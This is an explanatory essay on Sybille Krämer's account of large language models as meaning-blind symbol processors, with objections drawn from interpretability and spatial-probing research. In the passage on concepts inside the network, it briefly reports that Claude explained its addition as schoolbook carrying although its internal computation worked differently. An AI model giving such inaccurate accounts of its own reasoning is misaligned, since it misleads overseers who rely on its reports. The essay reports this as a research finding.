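# Sybille Krämer's interpretation of large language models and ChatGPT

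## Krämer's earlier work and the concepts she brings to chatbots

Sybille Krämer is a German philosopher of media, writing and formal symbol systems. She was professor of philosophy at the Freie Universität Berlin until she retired in April 2018, and has been a visiting professor at Leuphana University Lüneburg since March 2019. She also formerly sat on the German Science Council and in the Senate of the German Research Foundation, according to the biography in *Beyond Human-Machine Competition*, an announcement from HeiCAD, the AI centre of Düsseldorf's university. Since 2023 she has written and lectured about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict and generate it, and about the chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT. She argues that these systems operate on written language without grasping its meaning, and that this is a source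 of their power and not merely a defect.

Her main statements on generative AI, in order, are these:

- March 2023: the media scholar Jens Schröter interviewed her a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Krämer and Schröter (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a cultural technique*, discuss how her view of AI has changed since the 1990s.
- January 2024: Krämer, in *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The non-reason of chatbots"), a lecture at the University of Cologne, put her thesis on a single slide: chatbots generate plausible text without understanding sense or meaning.
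- 2025: Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, set out the argument step by step. The essay appeared in *Philosophy & Digitality*, a journal she co-edits.
- 2025: Krämer (2025), in *Der Stachel des Digitalen* ("The Barb of the Digital"), defended computational methods in the humanities in twelve theses. She admits in the preface that the new AI overran the writing of the book; the eleventh thesis deals with it.
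- 2025: her article "Digitalität kulturtechnisch betrachtet", in the *Zeitschrift für Kulturphilosophie*, connected contemporary AI with what she calls the cultural technique of flattening.
- July 2026: she lectured in Aachen on whether chatbots understand what they communicate. In the abstract, which appears in c:o/re's *Artificial Intelligence as Cultural Technique* (2026), she again separates the digital from the computer.
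- 2026: her Düsseldorf keynote, "Beyond Human-Machine Competition", belongs to a series for the 70th anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research, as HeiCAD's *On the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

Krämer developed most of the concepts in these texts before the chatbots existed, in her work on pen-and-paper arithmetic, Leibniz and the alphabet. Her 1988 book is named after one of them, the symbolic machine.

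### Calculating without numbers

A symbolic machine is a procedure for transforming written signs by rule. A person can carry it out with pen and paper without knowing what the signs mean. Suppose someone who has never heard of numbers has to add 27 and 35. They have a square table with the marks 0 to 9 along the top and down the side, and one or two marks in every cell. The instructions are as follows.

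1. Write the two strings one above the other, flush right.
2. Take the right-hand column, 7 and 5. The cell where row 7 meets column 5 contains 12. Copy its right-hand mark, 2, below the column, and its left-hand mark, 1, above the next column.
3. Take the next column, 2 and 3. The cell contains 5. A 1 stands above this column, so look up 5 and 1 as well. That cell contains 6. Write 6 below the column.
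4. No columns remain, so stop. The bottom row reads 62.

The clerk has attended only to shapes and positions. If the letters a to j replace the ten digits in both the table and the sum, the same steps turn "ch" and "df" into "gc". Krämer argues that, with the tables to hand, all four basic operations of arithmetic are a regular production of patterns and do not require awareness of number. She describes this arrangement of eye, hand, brain, signs, rules and paper as a "computer within us", which people used long before anyone built a computer.

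So people can calculate without interpreting the symbols or knowing why the method works. In *Culture, Technology, Cultural Techniques* (2013, first published in German in 2003), Krämer and Bredekamp call calculus a "mechanism of forgetting", since people can calculate with a zero without having to say what it is. They do not regard this as a loss. Written calculation spread from church and university circles to merchants and schools because it required no theory of numbers.

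Krämer also writes that truth becomes reducible to correctness. Anyone with the table can check whether the clerk copied the right cells by looking only at the marks, without thinking about numbers. If the table and the rules are sound, correct copying guarantees that 62 is the true sum. Somebody must first have established that carrying works, and in the conversation published by Krämer and Schröter she says this knowledge belongs to mathematicians, at best, and not to the people who calculate. She also confines the guarantee to algorithms that solve problems. An algorithm that predicts yields only a probability, however correctly it runs. On her account, then, a chatbot resembles the symbolic machine in operating without regard to meaning but lacks its reliability.

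### Operative writing and Leibniz

Krämer uses the term "operative writing" for writing that serves to calculate, such as decimal numerals or algebra. The numeral 62, for example, does not record speech, since an English reader says it as "sixty-two" and a German reader as "two-and-sixty". In operative writing, the signs and their rules can come before their interpretation. Her example is zero, which people used to calculate for centuries before, as she tells it, George Boole's idea of an empty set gave it a fitting logical interpretation.

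Krämer finds the general form of the idea in Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician who designed several calculi and, in her reading, first worked out what a calculus is. Leibniz observed that the equations of symbolic algebra become geometry if the letters stand for figures, arithmetic if they stand for numbers, and logic if they stand for concepts. For example, *ab* = *ba* means in geometry that a rectangle keeps its area when its sides change places, in arithmetic that three times five is five times three, and in logic that whatever is both red and round is both round and red.

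The same rules do not hold under every reading. *aa* = *a* is valid for concepts, since whatever is red and red is red, but among ordinary numbers only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Someone therefore has to check which domain fits which rules, and Krämer allows for this. She tells Schröter that formalisation is not an end in itself, and that it solves problems once people have found a consistent domain of objects for the calculus. Interpretation stops during the calculation and resumes afterwards. In a review of *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, Nunn (2025) identifies this return to interpretation as the point where chatbots differ from Leibniz. People who calculate set meaning aside for a time, whereas LLMs, as Krämer describes them, never come back to it.

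### Cultural techniques

Written arithmetic is also Krämer's standard example of a cultural technique, a socially shared, routine practice in which people use symbols as tools. Reading, writing and calculating are the classic cases. She argues that every technology has a culture behind it, but that this does not make it a cultural technique. A washing machine, for example, is not one because it works on laundry rather than signs.

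Krämer was one of the eight founding members of the Helmholtz Centre for Cultural Techniques, which started in Berlin in 1999 and wanted humanities scholars to pay more attention to the materials and techniques of what they study. The group added a social condition to the concept of a cultural technique, which was that mastering one gives people a basis for taking part in society and also divides them from those who lack it. Krämer and Bredekamp used the concept to oppose the habit of treating culture as a text to interpret. They point out that the Latin *cultura* once meant tilling fields and tending gardens, and they argue that a theory of culture should have room for what people do with things, images and formulas.

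They openly leave the term somewhat unspecific so that several disciplines can use it. That makes it easy to extend, and Krämer has applied it to keyboards, email and internet search. But she would "firmly" have excluded the expert systems of the last century, which applied specialists' knowledge in narrow fields. She judges today's AI differently because it has become part of everyday life.

These ideas rest on a view of civilisation that Krämer takes from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people increase the number of important operations they can perform without thinking about them. People drive cars without understanding engines and cook without knowing chemistry. Krämer claims that parts of intellectual work follow the same pattern.

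### The cultural technique of flattening

The German word *Verflachung* normally means a decline into shallowness, but Krämer uses it without its negative sense. Her "cultural technique of flattening" is the use of inscribed and illustrated surfaces, treated as if they had no depth, to order, explore and share things that are not themselves flat. The "as if" is deliberate, because every physical body has some depth. Ink lies on top of paper, and a chisel cuts into stone. The concept covers writing, drawings, tables, graphs, maps and screens. She argues that hardly any science, architecture, finance or bureaucracy would be possible without them.

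In the Cologne lecture, Krämer gives two reasons why losing a dimension helps. She begins with the human body and its three axes: front and back, left and right, up and down. People cannot see or control what lies behind them. A page has no such region because it lacks the front-to-back axis, which leaves a space that people can survey, alter, share and carry about.

Her other answer is that a surface, which has one dimension more than time and one fewer than the space people live in, can mediate between the two. A timeline turns a sequence of events into positions along a line. A musical score turns a melody into positions on a page, and the player turns them back into a melody. Likewise, when the clerk adds 27 and 35, the successive steps leave marks in neighbouring columns, where a second person can go through them again and find a mistake.

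Krämer linked flattening to the symbolic machine well before ChatGPT. In *Mathematizing power, formalization, and the diagrammatical mind or what does "computation" mean?*, Krämer (2014) argued that formalisation is itself a kind of spatial layout. Calculations and diagrams both use spatial relations to operate on things that are neither spatial nor visible. In "35", for example, the 3 counts for thirty only because of its position, which is all a clerk needs to know about it to calculate.

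Krämer opposes a picture of scholarship in which meaning always lies beneath the surface and interpretation uncovers it. She objects to making interpretation the sole mark of the humanities, not to interpretation itself. She calls flattening the vital nerve of the digital humanities, the branch of scholarship that applies computational methods to texts, images and other cultural material. Nunn accepts that description only if the field consists of number-crunching on large collections. Much of it does not. Scholars who annotate a text digitally add layers of information to it, and a digital edition that displays variant versions makes the text more complex rather than flatter. The objection limits what flattening explains about the humanities, but it does less to weaken Krämer's use of the concept for LLMs, which do process very large collections statistically.

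### Digital before the computer

Krämer defines digitisation as breaking a continuum into separate elements that people can encode and recombine more or less freely. Digitisation in this sense does not require a machine. She was already defending this definition in a February 2020 lecture, and bpb (2020), Germany's federal agency for civic education, published a recording of it.

The alphabet is her prototype. Speech flows, and its pauses do not match the spaces between written words. Alphabetic writing replaces this flow with a small set of letters that combine without limit. On a surface, the letters can also combine in directions that speech does not have, as in a crossword puzzle. Her other examples include the hexagrams of the Chinese *I Ching*, which use a two-valued code.

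A reader can find a name in an alphabetical telephone directory by comparing letters from left to right, without knowing anything about the person. The entries form no narrative and do not depend on each other; each has its own place in the order. Krämer and Schröter discuss this as a database principle that existed before databases and on which dictionaries and encyclopedias rely. Whether something counts as digital also depends on what it is compared with. Print is digital compared with speech, but analogue compared with a machine-readable file in which an editor has tagged every heading and footnote.

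An obvious objection is that, according to linguists, spoken language already builds words from a limited set of meaningless sounds, so speech would be digital before anyone wrote it down. Krämer replies that the phoneme, the linguist's unit of sound, is probably a product of the letter. This is the least secure step in her case, because children who cannot yet read still hear the difference between "bat" and "pat". Writing can hardly have created that contrast, even if it taught people to think of sounds as separate items. Her argument does not need this step, however, because if speech is partly digital too, digitality is even older than writing.

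### Fascination and criticism: the AI of the 1980s and 1990s

Krämer was writing about AI long before chatbots became popular, and in 1994 she edited a volume on mind, brain and artificial intelligence. AI in that period mostly processed symbols by explicit rules, and expert systems were its most prominent example. She tells Schröter that she was fascinated by how machine-like people had made their own thinking in written calculation and logical deduction, rather than by how human-like the machines were. Alan Turing had modelled his abstract computing machine on a person calculating by entering, rearranging and deleting symbols on squared paper, which became an endless tape in the machine. On this view, the early programs simulated a cultural technique rather than a brain.

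Her criticism began where researchers generalised symbol processing into a model of all human thinking, which fed what she calls the myth of "disembodied intelligence". Here she sided with the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that because people have bodies and find themselves in situations, they grasp the world intuitively before they explicitly handle symbols, and this grasp guides what they do. In Krämer's own, broader account, a brain is necessary for thinking but not sufficient; thinking also takes language, tools, other people, and a living body that belongs to an ecosystem. The fascination and the criticism are compatible, since both assume that rule-governed work with signs is a real part of human thought but only a part.

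People wrote down the rules of an expert system, much as someone once wrote down the clerk's instructions. An LLM instead acquires its internal model in training, and the result remains largely opaque. Krämer also grants that an LLM's statistics over tokens (the words, word fragments and punctuation marks it processes) no longer follow the compositional principle of formal languages, in which the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. The clerk adding 27 and 35 is therefore a much closer model of rule-based AI than of a chatbot. To explain chatbots, Krämer relies more on flattening and on the statistical patterns in written language.

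## How chatbots produce fitting text without interpreting it

Chatbots usually produce text that fits people's experience of the world, although they have no such experience. Krämer grants that this hardly seems possible without some understanding of the world. Her explanation begins with the text as a written object. Software cuts the text into tokens and represents them as points in a space. The chatbot then uses the distances between these points where a human reader would use meaning.

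Krämer attributes a chatbot's answers to a cycle that includes the model, users who word their prompts cleverly, a large part of humanity's written memory, and "legions" of click workers whose feedback steers the model towards acceptable replies.

### From text to points

In the Cologne lecture, Krämer describes tokens as meaningless groups of letters, which a chatbot strings together in the most probable way. In more detail, it works like this:

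1. A program splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list.
2. The model turns each number into a vector. This is a row of numbers that gives the token a position in a space, much as latitude and longitude give a town a position on a map.
3. In layer after layer, the model recalculates every vector with the help of the vectors before it.
4. From the last vector, it calculates how probable each token in the list is as the next one.
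5. The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Many tokens are whole words, so "meaningless groups of letters" is inaccurate. The error matters to Krämer's argument, which contrasts the meaningful units people read with the meaningless units machines process. But the contrast still holds in a different form, because even a whole word enters the model as an arbitrary number that carries no information about the word's meaning.

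Krämer thinks too few writers have noticed how important it is that data take the form of points. Her example is the date 20.01.2025, which for her represents a particular day, when she wrote part of her essay. But anyone can count forward from it to the next date without knowing what happened on either, so people can calculate with data while ignoring what the data represent. Points also come in large numbers, and clouds of points are well suited to statistics. The French philosopher René Descartes linked points to numbers in 1637 by using coordinates to translate geometry into arithmetic.

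Krämer wrongly gives the space of an LLM as many axes as the model has parameters, which would mean billions. A parameter is a number that training adjusts, whereas an axis is one place in a vector. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports that the vectors in the Llama-2 models have only 4,096 to 8,192 places, although the models have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Krämer's main claim still holds, since the model does calculate with positions. But the mistake hides part of the mechanism, because most of the parameters determine how the model moves the points in step 3, and Krämer says little about that movement.

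A space with thousands of axes is an odd case of flattening. Krämer answers that a computer, as a Turing machine, spreads data out on a surface, and a vector does fit on paper as a row of numbers. "Flat" then means that positions have replaced what the words are about, and no longer means two-dimensional.

### The line between cats and dogs

Krämer first illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. During training, a program gives less numerical weight to features that both animals share, such as fur and four legs, and more to features that set them apart, such as retractable claws or the shape of the snout. The pictures form two clouds of points, and the program calculates the line or curve between them. The closer a picture is to that line, the more doubtful its classification. The result is always a probability, for example 95% cat and 5% dog.

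People know that animals are not flat, can suffer and sometimes bite, whereas the program works only with the distance from the line. Krämer calls correlating spatial relations with relations of meaning a "trick" of cultural technique, and adds that correlation is not causation.

The example is classification, although Krämer presents it as clustering. A clustering program sorts pictures without labels, but here people have already labeled which pictures show cats, so human interpretation enters before the calculation starts. Chatbots depend less on such labels. In their basic training, the next token of an existing text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The example therefore explains distance well, but it is a rather poor guide to how chatbots are trained.

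It may also explain why her 2024 slides name convolutional neural networks as the architecture of chatbots. Those networks combine neighbouring parts of an image and are common in image recognition. Chatbots mostly run on transformers, in which a token can draw on any earlier token in the text. Krämer correctly identifies transformers as the architecture in the 2025 essay, and her next example depends on them.

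### "Bank" and its neighbours

The German word *Bank* can mean a financial institution or a bench. Krämer explains that the model identifies and weighs the surrounding words. "Customer" and "credit" point to the institution, while "pond" and "trees" point to the bench.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose each word has two coordinates, the first high for words about money and the second high for words about parks. The axes of a real model don't have such clear meanings. *Bank* starts at (5, 4), *Kredit* (loan) at (9, 1), *Kunde* (customer) at (8, 2), *Teich* (pond) at (1, 9) and *Bäume* (trees) at (2, 8).

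In a sentence that mentions a loan and a customer before *Bank*, let the model mix the vectors with weights of 0.4 for *Bank* itself, 0.4 for *Kredit* and 0.2 for *Kunde*:

0.4 × (5, 4) + 0.4 × (9, 1) + 0.2 × (8, 2) = (7.2, 2.4)

In a sentence that mentions a pond and trees instead, the same weights give:

0.4 × (5, 4) + 0.4 × (1, 9) + 0.2 × (2, 8) = (2.8, 6.8)

Two further invented points, *Sparkasse* (savings bank) at (8, 2) and *Stuhl* (chair) at (2, 7), show what has changed.

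| | Position of *Bank* | Distance to *Sparkasse* | Distance to *Stuhl* |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | (5, 4) | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| After loan and customer | (7.2, 2.4) | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| After pond and trees | (2.8, 6.8) | 7.1 | 0.8 |

A real transformer calculates the weights from the vectors themselves, transforms the vectors as well as mixing them, and repeats this over many layers. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in a working model. The vectors of the months tend to form a circle in calendar order. The English word "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the context made clear that it was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer.

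The example rests on distributional semantics, which traces a word's meaning to the text around it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) quotes the linguist J. R. Firth's summary of the idea, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". There is good evidence that words with related meanings occur together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words close together in WordNet, a database of word relations, tend to occur together, and that this tendency weakens quickly as their distance in WordNet grows.

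Krämer calls distributional semantics a minimal version of the view, common in philosophy since Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a word lies in its use. It keeps only the textual part of use and leaves out what people do with words when they address each other. If someone says "the bench is wet" to a friend who is about to sit down, the sentence is a warning. Novels and chat logs record many such warnings, so a model can pick up traces of this kind of use, but its training data doesn't contain the actual situations in which people warn each other.

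### From Berlin to Palermo

Krämer argues that an algorithm trained on enough writing about the geography of Europe can infer roughly how far Berlin is from Palermo, even if the distance appears in no document. This is hard to test with real cities because some web page probably does give the distance, so researchers have approached the question indirectly.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and saved the resulting vectors. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that converts a vector into latitude and longitude, on some of the places and tested it on the rest. For the largest model, the probe reached an R² of 0.911, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When they left a whole country out of the fitting, the probe tended to put its places in the right direction but at the wrong position.

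Barenholtz asked how much of this map word associations already contain. He replaced the model's vectors with static word vectors, which reflect the words that tend to appear near a given word and stay the same in every sentence. These reached 0.50 to 0.59. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the same places. Most of the model's lead came from putting places in the right country. Some of the clues to location were odd. Names of eastern places lay closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places lay closer to American universities.

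This supports Krämer, since a map emerges from usage that contains no coordinates. But the map is rough. Half of Llama-2's predictions were off by more than 758 km, which is nearly half the distance from Berlin to Palermo. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average.

Karkada and colleagues help explain why unstated relations can be recovered. They deleted every co-occurrence of two different months from Wikipedia's statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" tied each month to a season. Similarly, texts that never mention Berlin and Palermo together can relate both cities to Rome, the Alps or the weather.

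The closest test of Krämer's claim uses an invented map. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered 1,024 places over a square 100 km wide and trained a small language model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of them. They tested it on pairs they had left out. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model's distances were off by 0.11% on average, and after training on 40%, by 2.63%. Using a probe, they could also recover each place's position from the model's vectors to within about 1.2 km. So a language model can infer distances missing from its training text, although ordinary prose never contains measurements this dense.

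Models can also put such knowledge into words. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained models on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code number. When asked which city the place was, the models answered correctly 56% of the time.

A chatbot can also calculate the distance from Berlin to Palermo, a possibility Krämer does not consider. Both cities lie near 13.4 degrees east, so a model that has learned their latitudes can subtract one from the other (52.5 − 38.1 = 14.4 degrees) and multiply by 111 km per degree to get about 1,600 km. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models without tools. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on distances between given coordinates, but the best model at matching coordinates to cities succeeded only 23.0% of the time.

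Smaller open models do worse on fine detail. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Before extra training, two of the three produced descriptions that did worse than ones drawn at random. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) found that small models answered questions about "near" and "far" no better when the prompt gave the measured distance and the cut-off between the two words.

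A model can give good answers even when its internal map is poor. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), models trained on New York taxi routes usually found the shortest path, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from their answers looked little like Manhattan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a much more faithful map inside a model trained on random walks through the same streets, with 99.6% of the intersections readable from its vectors. Krämer's example is therefore sound as a claim about what models can extract from text, though the precision of the map depends heavily on the model and the data. Whether an internal map amounts to understanding is a separate dispute.

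### One text, two ways of processing it

Krämer used to distinguish operative writing from writing that records speech. For chatbots she needs a different distinction, because people and machines now work on the same everyday language. People divide it into words and sentences and interpret them, while machines divide it into tokens and calculate with them. She insists that both possibilities exist in the writing itself and are not just attitudes that an observer adopts.

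She compares this with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that Wittgenstein made famous. Viewers see a duck if they take the head to face left and a rabbit if they take it to face right, but never both at once. The lines also limit what they can see. The drawing stays the same whichever animal they see, just as a sentence stays the same whether someone reads it or a program processes its tokens.

Krämer says the analogy does not extend to the consequences, because going from interpretation to statistics changes how one can divide written language and what one can do with it. Another difference, which she does not mention, is that one person can see the duck and then the rabbit, but hardly anyone can see the statistics of a sentence by looking at it.

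For Krämer, interpretation restores depth to a flat inscription. An airport display, for example, is useful only when passengers read its rows as actual flights. A chatbot can skip this step because writing contains regularities that writers and readers never notice and don't need to notice, just as planets don't need to calculate their orbits. Krämer calls these regularities a "cultural unconscious".

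The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov found some of them in 1913, when he counted vowels and consonants in the first 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. About 43% were vowels. After a vowel, the next letter was another vowel only 13% of the time, but after a consonant it was a vowel 66% of the time. Pushkin presumably never thought about these proportions, yet they make the next letter easier to predict. An LLM does something similar with far longer contexts. (Krämer's essay attributes the novel to Gogol, but her slides have it right, and nothing depends on it.)

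Her other example is Alan Turing's work on the German cipher machine Enigma. She credits this work to letter statistics, which is partly true. One of his methods looked for letters that coincided between messages, which happens more often in German text than in random strings. But his codebreaking machine also needed people to guess the wording of messages, such as routine weather reports, from what the sender was likely to say. Enigma is therefore a better example of combining statistics with interpretation than of using statistics alone.

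### Is a language model a symbolic machine?

Chatbots fully share one feature of Krämer's symbolic machine: nobody has to interpret the signs. Given the parameters, a pencil and a very long time, a clerk could calculate the next token of a German sentence without recognising it as German. The use of statistics does not change this. Krämer tells Schröter that every operation with numbers is formal, and mentions the finding that women in Germany had an average of 1.58 children in 2021. The figure is correct, but it does not describe any individual woman.

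No one can point to the rule for *Bank* among an LLM's parameters the way a teacher can point to the rule for carrying in arithmetic. Strict compositionality does not carry over to LLMs either. In 62, each digit contributes a fixed value according to its place, but the vector for *Bank* depends on the preceding text. Krämer slightly overstates this difference, since Radouane and colleagues found that in most of the models they tested, the vectors for combined ideas such as "west of and far from" partly resembled combinations of the vectors for their parts.

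An LLM also can't guarantee correct results, because it is what Krämer calls a predictive algorithm, not a problem-solving one. The clerk could do a billion multiplications without a mistake and still produce a false sentence, because the calculation only determines which token is probable. Because such models are so opaque, Krämer wonders whether "explainable AI" is an illusion. She adds that the internal models change with every use, but this is normally wrong for chatbots. Their parameters stay fixed, like the clerk's printed table, until the developers update them, and only the text being processed changes.

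Krämer's account most needs correcting on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the successful ones more probable. She covers one form of it when she mentions the click workers, but developers also train current models on mathematics and programming tasks, where software can check the answer or run the code. After such training, the most probable next token may be the one most likely to lead to a solution that passes the test, not simply the one that best fits existing human writing.

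The regularities of written language explain less of a current chatbot's success than Krämer suggests, and her distinction between prediction and problem-solving has become less sharp. Any guarantee that an answer is correct still has to come from the check, not from the model. Her claim that chatbots produce text without interpreting it is less affected, because a program that compares two answers or runs code does not need to interpret them either.

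## Do chatbots understand language? Krämer's argument and the objections

If Krämer is right about the mechanism, a chatbot can produce fitting text without interpreting it. In her 2025 essay, she sorts the debate by how people answer the further question of whether it understands the text. At one end is the view that chatbots are meaning-blind, calculating the most probable continuation of a string of tokens without grasping any of its meaning. At the other end is the view that they are meaning-sensitive, which she defines as having a human-like understanding of language that guides what they write.

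Krämer argues that chatbots are blind to meaning, but she hopes readers will see her view as a third position. She calls this blindness a "productive force", while many others who deny that chatbots understand language regard it as a defect. Her reason is that people have also gained a great deal by handling signs without interpreting them, as a clerk does when adding 27 and 35 from a table.

Like the critics who call ChatGPT a parrot, Krämer holds that it does not understand sentences. She differs from them in how she evaluates this lack of understanding and in how much she tries to explain. In *Introduction*, the opening piece of the journal issue that contains her essay, Durt and Krämer reject the parrot comparison because repetition alone cannot produce relevant answers to so many different prompts.

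### The argument and its conclusion

Krämer does not number her premises, but her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Chatbots work only with calculable relations among tokens.
2. A flat inscription lacks a dimension, which people give back to it by interpreting it.
3. Calculating relations among tokens requires no interpretation.
4. Regularities in humanity's written memory, together with the people who read the output, explain why the output fits.

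So nothing requires anyone to ascribe understanding to the machine.

This conclusion is weaker than "chatbots do not understand", because an explanation can leave out something that is there. A physiologist could trace every nerve signal in the hand of a woman writing "the bench is wet" without needing the word "meaning", yet the woman knows what she is writing. In the Cologne lecture, Krämer claimed only that generating plausible text does not *rest on* the machine's understanding. She had been blunter in the conversation with Schröter, saying that these machines have "no mind, and no understanding".

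The four premises support the Cologne wording. The blunter version also needs the rule that one should not ascribe an ability unless some explanation requires it. The rule is sensible, but it makes the blunter version depend on whether written regularities and human readers explain the output.

The second premise is also hard to test. Krämer says few things are more disputed than what interpretation means, and she addresses only one aspect of it. If restoring depth means relating words to things, the premise is about access to the world. If it means working out a word's meaning in context, a model already does some of this when it separates the two senses of *Bank*. Krämer herself writes that such calculations can reconstruct the meanings of words and sentences numerically with surprising accuracy.

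### Two reasons against anthropomorphism

Krämer gives a practical and a theoretical reason for not describing chatbots in human terms. The practical reason is that people who think of AI as human-like tend to see it as a rival or a replacement, which makes sober judgment harder. The theoretical reason is that if a chatbot's skill were human-like, philosophers would naturally explain it with the concepts they use for minds, and would ask whether the chatbot has beliefs or consciousness. She wants to explain the skill without these concepts.

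Krämer's cautionary example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. The program mostly turned the last words of a patient's statement into a question, and Krämer writes that patients experienced it as an empathetic psychiatrist. ELIZA is good evidence against trusting first impressions, but neither of Krämer's reasons shows that chatbots lack understanding. A belief can encourage panic and still be true. And if a philosopher decides in advance to avoid the word "understanding", its absence from the finished account is not evidence that chatbots don't understand.

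In the conversation she published with Schröter, Krämer compares neural networks with aircraft. Birds inspired the first attempts at human flight, but airplanes do not imitate birds. Likewise, she says, correcting a network's errors resembles a teacher handing back a marked dictation more than anything in the brain. The comparison is apt, but it also supports an objection to her argument. Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a chatbot could also understand something while working quite differently from a person.

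### Concepts inside the network

The claim that chatbots work *only* with relations among tokens is open to a similar objection. A brain consists of cells that exchange signals, yet a person can use it to think about Texas. Likewise, a model that calculates with tokens might contain something that functions as a concept.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked for such structures in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's inner calculations. Many units of this second network respond to a recognisable concept, so the researchers could trace which concepts had influenced an answer, and then alter the original model to see if the answer changed.

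The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Before it answered, units for Texas became active, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When the researchers replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same units, for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, although the English and French words share no letter sequence and the Chinese word has no letters.

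Krämer might prefer their result on addition. For 36 + 59, one group of units estimated the rough size of the sum. Another group worked much like a cell in the clerk's table, giving a final digit of 5 for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, the schoolbook method. The explanation sounded human but did not match what had happened in the network.

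The method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example should be generalised with caution. Still, the Texas pattern did what a concept does in a simple inference. It linked a city to a capital, and putting a different concept in its place changed the conclusion. Krämer can reply that the pattern is still a position in a space. That is true, but a system that works with positions could then also have something like concepts, and she needs another reason to deny that it does.

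The premise that calculation requires no interpretation is much safer, but it does not settle whether chatbots understand language. In a famous version of the argument, published by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. A standard reply is that understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and paper, rather than to the person alone.

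Krämer cannot easily dismiss this reply, because she thinks people do much of their thinking in such arrangements. Adapting Wittgenstein, she asks Schröter why we locate thought in the head and do not say that the speaking mouth or writing hand also thinks. She could answer that her arrangements always include people who ultimately interpret the result. But a person using a chatbot also forms such an arrangement, and her answer would leave open how much of the understanding comes from the machine.

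### A proof that no reader has to complete

In Krämer's explanation, human readers give the output its meaning. This explanation works well for a poem or a piece of advice, where a generous reader can find meaning that nobody put there, but less well when a program checks the output.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. Anthropic had published the proof that September. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what is already there, so it rejects a proof with a missing step that a human reader might fill in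 without noticing.

So what readers bring to the text cannot explain this success. Published mathematics explains part of it, because a human proof had long been in print. But mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious, and a formal proof has to include them. If a student had filled in all those gaps, any examiner would conclude that the student understood the proof.

Krämer can answer that a formal proof is a symbolic machine in its purest form, and that a clerk who has never heard of Fermat could check every line by looking at the marks. But finding the lines is harder than checking them. The clerk has an instruction for each step of the check, but no table lists the next line of a proof. Krämer would have to say that finding a proof has turned out to be possible without understanding, as adding two numbers did earlier.

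Krämer could say the same of any performance by a machine, however good, and then no output could count against her thesis. The thesis could still be true, but she would be using "understanding" to mean something that only beings with bodies and a shared life have, so a chatbot's mistakes would not support the thesis either.

In the journal issue, Asghari and Biały take performance more seriously. They tested seven widely used models on theories of justice, according to Durt and Krämer's summary, and graded how well the models recalled, applied and reflected on the theories. One model showed sophisticated comprehension, while others gave confused or generic answers. These differences matter if understanding is an ability that comes in degrees, but on Krämer's view they show only that some meaning-blind systems are better than others.

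### From "no intelligence" to non-human understanding

Krämer's wording for what chatbots do has varied. In March 2023 she told Schröter that "precisely no intelligence is required" to produce plausible text. In the Cologne lecture of January 2024, she denied that chatbots rely on understanding and, towards the end, said that they have an "alien", non-human, operative intelligence, which is nevertheless socially constituted. In the 2025 essay, she counts LLMs among the software that develops "non-human forms of meaning, understanding, cognition, and intelligence".

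Krämer still denies that chatbots have human-like understanding. In a chapter title in *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, she asks why they do not understand what they "answer" (her quotation marks). She combined this denial with talk of intelligence in a single lecture, so she evidently sees no conflict between them. Her 2023 sentence was probably about human intelligence, and her later ones make that restriction explicit. She has therefore clarified her main point rather than changed it, but she now describes the machine with words she had wanted to avoid, adding the adjective "non-human".

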